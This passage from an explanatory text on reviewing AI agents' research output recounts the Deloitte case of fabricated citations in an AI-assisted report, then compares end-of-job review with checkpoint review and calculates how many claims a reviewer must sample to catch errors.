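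Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for not following appropriate review and oversight processes. It is unclear how carefully anyone had checked the references against their sources, so the case does not show how many errors a thorough review would have missed.

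Looking up the titles would have exposed the invented books, but it would not have been enough for a real article by Terry Carney that the report cited under a false title. According to the journalist's query, Deloitte had used the article to justify principles of software design, but it argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Even with the correct title, the article would not support the claim.

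Deloitte corrected the references and revised the summary of the court case, which had also contained errors. It maintained that none of this affected its findings or recommendations. The department asked Deloitte to refund the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the original contract value, and CFO Dive reported that it had done so.

### Reviewing at the end or at checkpoints

A single review at the end is the easiest to organise and covers everything the reader will see. But if the reviewer finds a serious fault, the agent may have to repeat much of the work. Checkpoints between stages reduce this rework because the agent only has to repeat the latest stage.

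Suppose a job has k steps, each with probability q of a serious fault, and the reviewer notices every such fault. With review only at the end, the agent must repeat the whole job after a fault. With a review after every step, it repeats only that step. The expected numbers of steps are

end review: k / (1 − q)ᵏ

review after every step: k / (1 − q)

For ten steps and a 5% chance of a fault in each, this gives 16.7 steps with review at the end and 10.5 with checkpoints. But with checkpoints the reviewer would have to do about 10.5 reviews instead of 1.7. Reviewing one step may take less time than reviewing a finished report, but an agent's time is usually much cheaper than a person's, so saving six steps would seldom justify nine more reviews.

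A better reason for checkpoints is that some errors are easier to see early. When the sub-agent has just written its note on the footbridge, a reviewer can check the cost against page 31 in a minute or two. Once the briefing is finished, a reviewer who follows its citation ends up at the wrong document.

Details that an agent leaves out early also tend to stay out. In the study by Xu and colleagues, an average of 9.4 facts per task could not be recovered from the reports after the first stage. After the fourth stage the average was 22.3, of which 18.9 came from earlier stages. A reviewer can ask the agent about such details while they are still in its context, and the agent's score of 93.6% suggests that it would usually answer correctly. But the reviewer has to know what to ask. A good question for the council at that point would be "What does each cost include?"

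Review checkpoints are most useful just after an agent condenses a long source, or shortly before compaction discards material from the context. The final version still needs its own check. In Deloitte's case, even a perfect review of the research would have missed the errors that arose when staff later used AI to format the citations.

Frequent interruptions may have less effect than expected. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The choice of method had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on whether they managed to correct them.

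### How many claims to sample

Checking a sample takes less time than checking every claim, but it works well only if errors are common or the reviewer knows where to look. Suppose the council's final report has 200 claims, four of them wrong. The reviewer picks n claims at random and recognises any error among them. The probability that the sample contains none of the four is

P(no error) = (200 − n)(199 − n)(198 − n)(197 − n) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197)

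The chance that the sample contains no errors is 5.1% for n = 104 and 4.9% for n = 105. The reviewer must check 105 claims, more than half the report, to have a 95% chance of including at least one error in the sample. The next table gives the sample needed for other numbers of errors. The hours in the table assume ten minutes per claim, the time annotators needed per sentence in the study by Hirsch and colleagues.

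| Wrong claims among 200 | Claims to check for a 95% chance of meeting one | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 32 hours |
| 4 | 105 | 17.5 hours |
| 20 | 27 | 4.5 hours |

Checking a sample of 27 claims would be a sensible test for a fault that affects a tenth of a report's claims. Errors with a common cause, like those from Deloitte's formatting step, are often numerous enough to find this way, but the sample would probably miss a single wrong figure in an otherwise careful report.

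A sample of 105 is also much more likely to contain at least one of the four errors than all of them. It contains 2.1 on average, and the chance that it contains all four is only 7%. Correcting only the errors in the sample would leave an average of 1.9 in the report, so a reviewer who finds an error should look for its cause and check other claims that it could have affected.

Reviewers also miss errors in claims they check. If they had a 60% chance of noticing each error in the claims they checked, they would need to check 176 claims to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one of the four errors. Sampling would then save very little work compared with reading everything.

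It helps to check the claims most likely to be wrong. If the report contains 40 figures and all four errors are among them, a random sample of 21 figures has a 95% chance of including at least one. The benefit depends on guessing correctly where the errors are, so some checks should still come from the rest of the report. Reviewers should always check claims that a decision depends on, such as the bridge replacement cost the council will rely on.

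The reviewer can look for omissions by sampling passages from the sources, since neither tracing claims nor sampling them can reveal what was left out. With the feasibility study, the obvious place to start is the text around each cost estimate, where the words "excluding maintenance" appear.
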